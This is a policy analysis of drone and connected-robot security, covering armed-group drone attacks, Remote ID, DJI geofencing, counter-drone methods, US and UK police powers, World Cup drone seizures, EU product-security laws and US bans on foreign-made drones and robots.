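The UN's bulletin lists two "swarm" attacks, one with at least 15 drones, and defines a swarm as a network of connected drones under a single command centre. But 15 people flying one drone each could look the same from the ground. The bulletin also records three drones guided through a cable. These are a sign of growing technical skill, but a person still flies them.

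The lack of confirmed attacks by self-guided drones is weaker evidence than it seems that none have happened. Witnesses can't tell whether a pilot or a program controlled a drone in its last few seconds, and the explosion may destroy the computer whose data would show which it was. Yearly attack counts don't record how each drone was guided either.

### Cheap autonomy or skilled people

Some analysts expect cheap autonomy to give small groups abilities that only states had until recently. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the war in Ukraine has created a large industry that makes small, inexpensive guidance equipment. Colombia's history gives this view some support, since its armed groups went from a handful of drone attacks to hundreds within two years, faster than the army could build defences.

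Others argue that skill, explosives and organisation will remain the main limits. Commercial drones have been on sale almost everywhere for more than a decade, but sustained campaigns have come from groups that already had money, safe territory and bomb makers. War on the Rocks reports that the ELN has added drone training to its guerrilla courses. UNMAS cites reports that members of Colombian and Mexican criminal groups joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn about drones, which suggests that they valued experience enough to travel for it.

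Both views can be put in terms of what a group runs out of first. If each pilot can control k drones at once, the number of drones it can send at one time is

n = min(pilots × k, armed drones available)

Suppose a group has ten pilots and 12 armed drones. Software that lets each pilot fly five drones instead of one would let the group send 12 drones at once instead of ten, because it has only 12. If it had 50 armed drones, the same software would raise the number from ten to 50. Autonomy would therefore add little for a lone attacker who can't obtain explosives, but it could add a great deal for the ELN or a Mexican cartel.

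The record so far fits the second view better, since a shortage of autonomous software doesn't seem to have stopped any group that mounted a large campaign. That could change as the police and army get better at jamming, because a group whose pilots keep losing their radio links has more reason to want a drone that can finish the flight by itself. The earliest reliable sign of this change would probably come from drones that Colombian forces recover intact, if the government published what software it found on them.

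## Tracking, blocking and seizing hostile drones

Better passwords don't stop armed groups from using drones they own, so someone has to stop those drones from outside. Police or soldiers must identify the ordinary drones in the sky, detect any that don't identify themselves, decide which ones are dangerous and stop them in time. For a hostile drone that doesn't identify itself, the chance of success is

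P(success) = P(detect) × P(decide in time | detect) × P(stop | decide)

Suppose defenders detect 90% of hostile drones, decide correctly in time on 80% of those, and stop 70% of the drones they act against. They would stop only about half of all hostile drones, even though each step works fairly well.

### Remote ID

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones in the United States to broadcast their identity and position while flying. It calls the system Remote ID and compares it to a licence plate. At least once a second, the drone sends a unique number, its position, height and speed, and the operator's location. Owners of older drones can attach a transmitter that sends the take-off point instead of the operator's location. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so many phones can receive it, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner.

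*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used Remote ID receivers to study drone flights near airports in Indiana and Florida. Nearly 80% of the activity took place within about 550 metres of the operator and no more than 90 metres up. An officer who picks up a signal can therefore often walk to the operator, but has to hurry because most flights last less than 35 minutes. In December 2024, Boston police used a drone's broadcast to find and arrest two men flying it near Logan airport, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*.

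The company that supplied the receivers estimates their range at about 6 kilometres in towns and 13 kilometres in the countryside. The FAA originally proposed that drones also report their position over the internet but dropped the idea as impractical, so a flight is recorded only if a receiver is within range.

### What the police can find out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that state and local police knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it. To learn who owned a drone, an officer had to ask one of 25 FAA agents who covered the whole country and typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response.

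According to GAO's later updates, by January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up drone owners directly. The Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part. Homeland Security had expected to finish a Remote ID app for police by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for news of it in 2026. GAO considers the FAA's duty to inform police fulfilled because the FAA demonstrated an app at a police conference in March 2026, though that is weak evidence that ordinary patrol officers know how to use one.

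Many drones still don't comply with Remote ID rules. Wallace and colleagues obtained FAA figures for April 2025 that show Remote ID on 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones, or about 40% overall. These figures leave out unregistered drones and may include some no longer in use. Rupprecht Law, an American law practice, examined a much smaller group of about 7,500 registered aircraft from four manufacturers and found that 62% appeared not to comply.

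### Drones that don't broadcast

Remote ID works only if the owner cooperates. Someone planning an attack can disable it or use a drone that never had it, and a Remote ID receiver won't detect that drone. Some drones are also exempt, including recreational drones weighing 250 grams or less. In January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and left a hole in its wing. DroneXL (2025) reports that the drone appeared to be a DJI model light enough to qualify for the exemption.

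If another sensor has detected a drone, the absence of a Remote ID broadcast could be a warning, but its value depends on how many harmless drones are also silent. Suppose one drone in 1,000 near a stadium is hostile and doesn't broadcast. If 60% of the harmless drones don't broadcast either, only one silent drone in 600 is hostile. If just 5% of the harmless drones are silent, about one silent drone in 50 is hostile. Better compliance among ordinary owners would therefore help police pick out the drone of an attacker who had disabled Remote ID, although it would not identify the attacker.

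### DJI's no-fly zones

A manufacturer can also program a drone not to enter certain areas, which is called geofencing. DJI, the largest drone maker, introduced this voluntarily in 2013 to keep customers' drones away from places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, it replaced the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that operators can ignore. It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

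DJI (2025) argues that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight under aviation rules, and that Remote ID has made enforcement much easier since 2013. The old system also created work for DJI, because police, surveyors and others with permission to fly in a restricted area had to ask the company to unlock it. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, said the company had processed more than a million such requests in a year, according to Japan Today.

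IDGA reports that Brendan Schulman, who previously held a similar post at DJI, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and warned that it could greatly affect pilots who know little about airspace rules. Other experts want the FAA to make geofencing compulsory for all manufacturers. The FAA told Hunterbrook that it does not require geofencing (*China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*).

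Wallace and colleagues predicted that the change would lead to more flights into restricted areas, but FAA counts of reported drone sightings near airports show no lasting rise so far. Airspace Watch (2025), an anonymous website, gives 411 reports for the first quarter of 2025, about 26% more than a year earlier. Even if DJI's decision contributed to that increase, it did not last, as the figure for the same quarter of 2026 was 320. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 601 for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 617 a year earlier. The near-doubling in the headline is relative to winter, when fewer people fly drones.

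These counts are a poor test of geofencing. They cover only airports, most are reports from pilots who glimpsed something in flight, and other changes since 2025 may have hidden any effect it had. Geofencing may also have prevented fewer flights than its supporters assume. An earlier study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it strictly blocked them, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*.

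Geofencing was always better at stopping careless owners than determined attackers, who can choose a drone without it. The strongest argument for restoring it is that it would reduce careless flights, leaving police with fewer drones to investigate.

### Detecting a drone and judging its purpose

To find drones that don't identify themselves, defenders use radar, cameras, microphones and receivers that pick up control signals. Each has weaknesses, so defenders usually combine several. Radar can mistake a small drone for a bird, a camera needs a clear view, and a microphone works poorly in a noisy city.

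People also report drones that aren't there. In June 2026 the crew of an airliner reported a possible drone near Newark airport, but the FAA and police found no evidence of one. Three days later a pilot approaching New York's Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone at about 900 metres, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

Even a confirmed detection leaves little time to work out whether a drone belongs to a television crew, a lost hobbyist, the police or an attacker. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds.

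Remote ID data alone may not show what a drone is doing. On 24 July 2024 the FAA restricted flights over part of Indianapolis for a VIP visit, and Wallace and colleagues' receivers picked up two drones there at the time. One was well placed to watch the protected area, and the researchers suspected the police were flying it. The other had a poor view and didn't look like a security flight. The researchers had both drones' positions, speeds and heights but still couldn't establish what either was doing.

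### Four ways to stop a drone

**Jamming** can block the drone's control link, its satellite signals or both. The drone's response depends on how the manufacturer programmed it. Many camera drones land or fly back to their takeoff point, which is usually safe. A drone that has also lost its satellite position may drift with the wind. An armed drone may come down on bystanders, as reportedly happened when police jammed the drones attacking their headquarters in Cúcuta.

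**Spoofing** can send a drone the wrong way or bring it down, but the 2012 Texas trials suggest that guiding it to a safe landing is much harder. A false signal can also mislead any other receiver in range, including those on airliners and ambulance helicopters.

**Radio takeover** means sending commands that the drone accepts as its operator's. When it works, it carries the least risk to bystanders because police can land the drone where they choose. They can also keep it as evidence. But the defenders must already know how that model communicates, and takeover may still fail if the manufacturer has secured the radio link well.

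**Physical interception** includes nets, interceptor drones, gunfire, lasers and high-powered microwaves. It can work even if the drone isn't receiving any signals, but the drone or its pieces may fall on people. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 100 metres would hit the ground at about 160 kilometres per hour. A real drone falls more slowly, but one that weighs a kilogram could still kill someone. Bullets that miss can also hit people, and a laser can dazzle a pilot. An interceptor that catches the drone in a net and carries it away avoids some of these dangers.

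Counter-drone equipment has already interfered with airliners. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington received false warnings of an imminent collision. Senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused them by testing counter-drone equipment nearby, on frequencies close to those of the aircraft's warning system, even though the FAA had advised against it.

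Few independent success rates have been published for these methods. The FAA has tested jamming and forced landings near airports, and authorities are considering lasers and microwaves, according to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*. In July 2026, FAA researchers joined the Transportation Security Administration for five days of tests at a range in Florida. The FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026) reports that they examined the equipment's performance and its use of the radio spectrum in an airport setting. Airports need both measurements because a jammer that stops drones could also disrupt landing aircraft.

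### Drones that rely less on radio and satellites

Jamming, spoofing and radio takeover all work through signals the drone receives, so defenders have fewer ways to interfere with a drone that needs fewer signals.

| Method | Drone flown by radio | Drone following stored satellite coordinates | Drone guided by cable or its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Can cut the control link | Can remove its position fix | Little effect |
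| Spoofing | Can upset its position, though the pilot may notice | Can send it off course | Little effect |
| Radio takeover | Works if the defender knows the link | No live link to take over | No radio link to take over |
| Physical interception | Works if it hits | Works if it hits | Works if it hits |

Drones guided by cable or camera are already in use in Colombia and Ukraine. They send out fewer radio signals, which makes them harder to detect with a radio receiver.

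Some drones combine more than one kind of guidance. A drone that uses a camera for its final approach may still need satellite navigation to get there, so jamming could work early in the flight and fail near the target. As more drones combine these kinds of guidance, defenders will have to depend more on physical interception, the method with the greatest danger from falling debris. Interception is also hard to use against many drones at once, because a net or an interceptor usually stops one at a time, whereas a jammer can affect every drone in range.

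### Who may act in the United States

Until December 2025, only a few federal bodies could legally disable a drone in the United States. DroneXL (2025) lists the defence and homeland security departments, the FBI and the Secret Service. A local police officer who jammed or shot down a drone risked breaking laws written for other purposes. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one in flight could be a federal crime. Intercepting its signals could also count as wiretapping.

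The SAFER SKIES Act exempts trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies from these laws under certain conditions (Fox Rothschild, 2026). President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. The agencies may detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to people or to places such as critical infrastructure, stadiums and prisons. The Act doesn't give the same power to private guards, stadium owners or householders.

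The Justice and Homeland Security departments implemented the powers through a rule that took effect on 1 July 2026. Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the federal government must also review and approve the equipment. This should keep the most disruptive devices away from city streets if the reviewers test them under realistic conditions. The departments skipped the usual public consultation, citing urgency, and invited comments afterwards. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense* puts federal funding for counter-drone work at $500 million over 2026 and 2027.

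CTIA, which represents American mobile phone companies, has objected to related decisions on jamming by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator. It argues that FCC staff departed from the Commission's interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The dispute matters to the wider public because a jammer near a stadium could also interrupt phone service and emergency calls.

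### Police powers in Britain

Britain gave its police wider powers against drones in the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, more than four years before the American law. A constable who reasonably suspects an offence can order the person flying a drone to land it. To interfere with its radio signals or bring it down, the police normally need authorisation from a senior officer, who must consider the action necessary and proportionate. The 2021 law extended an existing authorisation system for covert police work, such as entering property to plant a listening device.

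American officers must complete federal training and use federally approved equipment, while British forces rely more on senior officers' judgment about each operation. The American system should produce more uniform standards, but a small force may wait a long time for training and equipment. Under either system, authorisation is most useful if police obtain it before an event, because a request made after a drone appears could easily take longer than the flight.

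### The 2026 World Cup

The football World Cup, held in the United States, Canada and Mexico from 11 June to 19 July 2026, was the largest recent test of American drone defences. A White House official told ABC News that all 78 matches in the United States had counter-drone technology (*All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). Anyone who flew a drone into the restricted airspace risked confiscation of the drone, a fine of up to $100,000 and criminal charges, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

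The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter these zones and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Authorities had seized the first 300 by 24 June, some of them in the air (ABC7 New York, *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup*, 2026). In Los Angeles, the FBI seized 59 drones around two stadiums and several fan zones.

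The seizures show that authorities could find and confiscate drones on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that authorities could protect against an attack. An agent can seize a drone by following its Remote ID signal to a hobbyist in a car park, without jamming or intercepting anything. The totals don't separate such cases from drones stopped in flight, or careless owners from people who meant harm. They also don't show how many seizures involved local police, whose new rule took effect nearly three weeks into the tournament.

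Seizures were roughly 44% of detections. The other drones may have turned back, landed before anyone reached them or flown over the crowd. The count of 1,600 detections also excludes any drones that the sensors missed. To measure how well the defences would stop an attacker, the FBI could fly unannounced test drones at a protected stadium, including some that don't broadcast or use a radio link, and publish the share that its teams stopped.

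## Product security laws and bans on foreign-made machines

Governments can control which machines companies may sell, whereas police can act against a hostile drone only once it is flying. The European Union is requiring all manufacturers, wherever they are based, to secure their products. The United States has relied more on blocking technology based on where it comes from or who controls its maker.

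### Which machines the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to another device or a network. This generally includes robot vacuums, talking toys, delivery robots and humanoids, and Chinese makers have the same duties as German ones. The law entered into force on 10 December 2024. Makers had to start reporting exploited security flaws on 11 September 2026 and must meet the main design and repair requirements from 11 December 2027.

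A maker's servers count as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. This matters for home robots, because the flaws in DJI's and Shark's vacuums were on the servers. An assessment that covered only the vacuum and its app would be incomplete.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act excludes some of the machines that researchers have attacked. Springlex's copy of the provision, *Article 2 Scope*, lists type-approved road vehicles and certified aviation products among the exclusions. Cars already have to meet UN Regulation No. 155. However, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, vehicle systems sold separately remain in scope, so a connected gadget that an owner adds to a car may have to comply even though the car does not.

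The law covers an ordinary camera drone, which can be sold without an aviation certificate, but not a large cargo drone that needs one. It also excludes approved marine equipment and products developed exclusively for defence or national security, so it would not cover a version of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 built only for soldiers.

The European Commission can exempt further products if other EU rules protect them equally well. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) exempts light vehicles, including motorcycles, on this basis.

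### What makers will have to do

A maker must assess its product's security risks and design the product to deal with them. It may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. The product must have secure default settings, control who can access it, and protect its data, commands and programs from tampering.

After the sale, a maker must fix flaws without delay and give researchers a way to report them. It must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

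These requirements should rule out the encryption keys that Unitree's robots shared in 2025 and the administrator password common to all Yarbo robots. But the law is general and doesn't explicitly require each robot to have its own key. The maker decides how to meet each requirement, and for most products it can also assess compliance itself. Talking toys like Eiliko need an independent assessor unless the maker fully follows recognised standards. Outside assessors can also miss problems, as TÜV SÜD did when it tested DJI's Romo.

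### Reporting exploited flaws

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, published on cyberresilienceact.eu, gives makers 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning after learning that someone is exploiting a flaw. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

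If the rule had applied in 2024, Ecovacs would probably have had to tell the authorities and the owners about the vacuum hijackings soon after it understood them, months before a news report made them public.

The duty would not have applied to most of the other flaws in home and walking robots, because it requires evidence that someone exploited the flaw maliciously. Azdoufal, Makris and Laflamme were researchers, and nobody is known to have used their findings to attack owners. From December 2027, the separate duty to fix flaws without delay will cover such cases. SharkNinja left a server flaw open for about four months after a private report, which would be hard to defend under that duty.

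### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals more with injury than with data. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines placed on the market before then follow the 2006 directive. A 2024 amendment added emergency procedures but did not change the start date.

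Under the regulation's section on "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine must not create a dangerous situation. The maker must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention. Another section requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to make the machine dangerous. *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from the certification company Nemko, mentions a draft standard, prEN 50742, that should give makers more detailed instructions.

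The regulation also limits remote supervision of mobile machines that work autonomously. A supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. If the maker builds that limit into the machine, it also applies to an intruder who has the supervisor's password.

An emergency stop must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Makris remotely restarted a Yarbo robot after its owner had stopped it, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. But the 2006 directive already contains the same principle, so repeating it in a new law does not guarantee that manufacturers will follow it.

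Many home robots fall outside the regulation. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* lists the original proposal's exclusions, including household appliances and machines specially designed for the military or police, and the final law kept both exclusions. The regulation therefore doesn't cover robot vacuums, but it usually covers robot lawnmowers because garden machinery doesn't count as a household appliance.

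### The US rule on connected cars

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned Chinese and Russian technology in the equipment that connects cars to the outside world, for example over the mobile network, and in the software that drives cars without a person. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to connection hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers with close enough ties to China or Russia also can't sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

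Carmakers usually begin selling each model year's cars during the previous calendar year, so the 2027 bans already affect cars in showrooms. JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* notes that the rule covers only passenger vehicles and that BIS planned a separate rule for commercial vehicles. Manufacturers must declare each year that they comply.

The rule depends on who supplied the technology, not on how secure it is. It would not have blocked sales of the Jeep, Kia, Subaru or Nissan in the earlier demonstrations, because none of their makers was Chinese or Russian.

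### Foreign drones and DJI's challenge

The FCC has restricted foreign-made drones through its power to authorise radio equipment. Companies generally need its authorisation to sell a device that transmits radio signals, and it can't authorise new equipment on its Covered List of security risks. On 22 December 2025, it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The change applied to new models, and people could still use drones the FCC had already authorised (FCC, 2025).

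The FCC has since narrowed the ban. Drones on a Defense Department list of trusted models are exempt until 1 January 2028, as are drones that count as American-made under federal purchasing rules. Toy drones have been exempt since June 2026. Makers of other drones can apply for individual approval, but the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) reports that they can lose it if they don't follow an agreed plan to move production to the United States. That condition serves industrial policy as well as security, because moving a factory doesn't by itself fix a badly designed server.

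The FCC is also considering whether to stop sales of older foreign models. In July 2026 it named nine companies whose authorised products it proposed to block. In August it added Anzu Robotics, an American company whose drones come from Malaysia. Public reports link Anzu's products to technology licensed from a company that Congress had singled out, so a drone's origin can be hard to determine. Under the proposal, existing owners could keep flying their drones.

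A broader proposal would restrict drones that the FCC calls "military-grade". DroneXL (2026) lists seven categories: drones that can swarm, carry military equipment, sense heat, use lidar or spray chemicals, drones that weigh at least 25 kilograms, and docking stations. On 1 December, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described these restrictions as proposed.

DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026) challenges the December 2025 listing in court, arguing that the FCC exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the company's constitutional rights. In March the FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, because FCC staff had made the decision and the full Commission had not yet reviewed it. DJI opposed the request in April, and there appears to be no public ruling so far.

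In a separate case, DJI is challenging its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. On 14 August a federal appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the list, as Godoy and Freifeld (2026) reported in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*. The decision leaves the FCC's restrictions in place (McNabb, 2026).

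### Chinese robots

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would make federal agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) reports that the bill would bar robots with unacceptable risks from entry and automatically restrict any robot not reviewed within a year. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in July. Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reports that the House also passed a bill to stop the military using Chinese robots, but that bill needed the Senate's approval.

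On 28 July, without waiting for either bill, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List, so it can no longer authorise new models. Conventus Law explains that the term includes humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots that meet certain conditions. A robot counts as foreign if it doesn't qualify as American-made under federal purchasing rules, so the restriction covers German and Japanese robots as well as Chinese ones. The Defense Department can approve exceptions.

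### Which failures the rules address

The table compares the rules with five kinds of failure described in earlier sections. "US origin bans" combines the car rule with the FCC's actions on drones and robots.

| Failure | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation | US origin bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secrets | Yes, through access control and secure defaults | If an intruder could create danger | Only by keeping the product out |
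| Excessive permissions | Yes, including on the maker's servers | If an intruder could create danger | Only by keeping the product out |
| Deceived sensors | Little direct protection | Partly, where deception could cause injury | No |
| Tampered models | Partly | Partly | Only if the supplier is banned |
| Hostile owners | No | No | No direct protection |

These laws and bans protect least against people who misuse their own machines. The FCC's proposal on swarming drones comes closest to addressing this, but it would leave other drones on sale and would not apply in Colombia.

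The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to protect data from manipulation is poorly suited to sensor spoofing, because the deception occurs when a false laser pulse reaches the lidar, before there is any data to protect. The Machinery Regulation is more useful because it requires makers to consider how an outsider could make a machine dangerous, which might lead them to add a second sensor or an independent brake. Neither law covers approved passenger cars, the focus of most lidar spoofing research.

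Both EU laws require some protection against changes to software, which should help if an intruder replaces a robot's model after the sale. Complying with them is less likely to reveal a backdoor that a contractor added to the model during training. A ban could exclude a distrusted supplier, but a dishonest contractor might work anywhere.

### The case for bans

Security duties are designed for makers that want to keep intruders out. They offer little protection if a government orders the maker to give it access to the robots, which would accept even harmful updates and commands from the maker as genuine. This is a realistic concern even when a company doesn't want to harm its customers, because China's intelligence law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

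The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the government's finding that hostile actors could use data from foreign robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots". Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* describes a hidden connection from Unitree's older Go1 robot dog to a cloud service in China. Researchers later found the connection running on networks at universities including MIT and Princeton. This shows that a route into the robots existed, but not that the Chinese government used it.

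Supporters also want to act before Chinese robots become common, because they would then be much harder to replace. At the July hearing, Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, argued that China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). But the association isn't a neutral witness, since American robot makers would benefit commercially from the ban.

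Some of the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't fully assess it. In DJI's case over the Pentagon list, the appeals court noted that the government had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The court faulted the lower court for looking only at the unclassified record, but didn't conclude that the claim was false.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities consider a supplier's circumstances as well as technical flaws when they judge whether a product poses a serious risk. They could therefore act against a particular product without excluding every foreign maker.

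### The case against bans

American companies make similar mistakes. In 2026 Unitree fixed its server flaw faster than the American company SharkNinja did, and Ghost Robotics, also American, has published no fix for the Vision 60. These examples show that country of origin is a poor guide to whether a stranger can take over a particular machine, though they don't establish which country's robots are safer on average.

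Cost is another objection. DroneXL points out that fire departments, rescue teams, surveyors and farmers use the thermal cameras, lidar and sprayers that the FCC wants to classify as military-grade. *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026) reports that many people who responded to the FCC supported the popular Chinese models. A rescue team that can't afford an American replacement may keep an old drone longer or do without one.

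The robot market has fewer alternatives to Chinese machines. Companies shipped about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Unitree and AgiBot, both Chinese, each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. An analyst quoted in the story expected the ban to protect American developers from price competition without slowing China's industry much.

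A ban can also make existing machines harder to repair. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that the FCC allows robots it has already authorised to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Someone who bought a Unitree G1 in July 2026 can count on less than two and a half years of permitted updates, about half the minimum that the Cyber Resilience Act will normally require. The FCC may extend the date, as it did for some drone exemptions. If it doesn't, makers could have no lawful way to fix known flaws in these robots, except through changes on their own servers.

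### Measuring the effects

It is too early to tell whether any of these rules reduces attacks. The Machinery Regulation and most of the Cyber Resilience Act don't apply yet, and makers have been reporting exploited flaws for less than three months. The American car bans have applied to only one model year. The drone ban is almost a year old, but people can still fly the drones they already had, so it can hardly have changed the number of vulnerable drones in use.

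Repair rates should give the earliest useful evidence of whether the Cyber Resilience Act is working. About half of published robot flaws now have a confirmed fix. If that share rises for flaws published after December 2027, and makers also fix them faster, the law may be working. Comparing Europe with the United States would probably understate its effect, because makers often ship the same software to both.

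The main benefit of a ban is much harder to measure, because a foreign government that could commandeer the robots might wait years to do it or never try. Researchers could at least buy the replacement machines and test them for the same flaws. A police force that replaces a Unitree robot with a domestic one that accepts commands without a login reduces the risk of interference by the Chinese government but makes it easier for someone nearby to hijack the robot.
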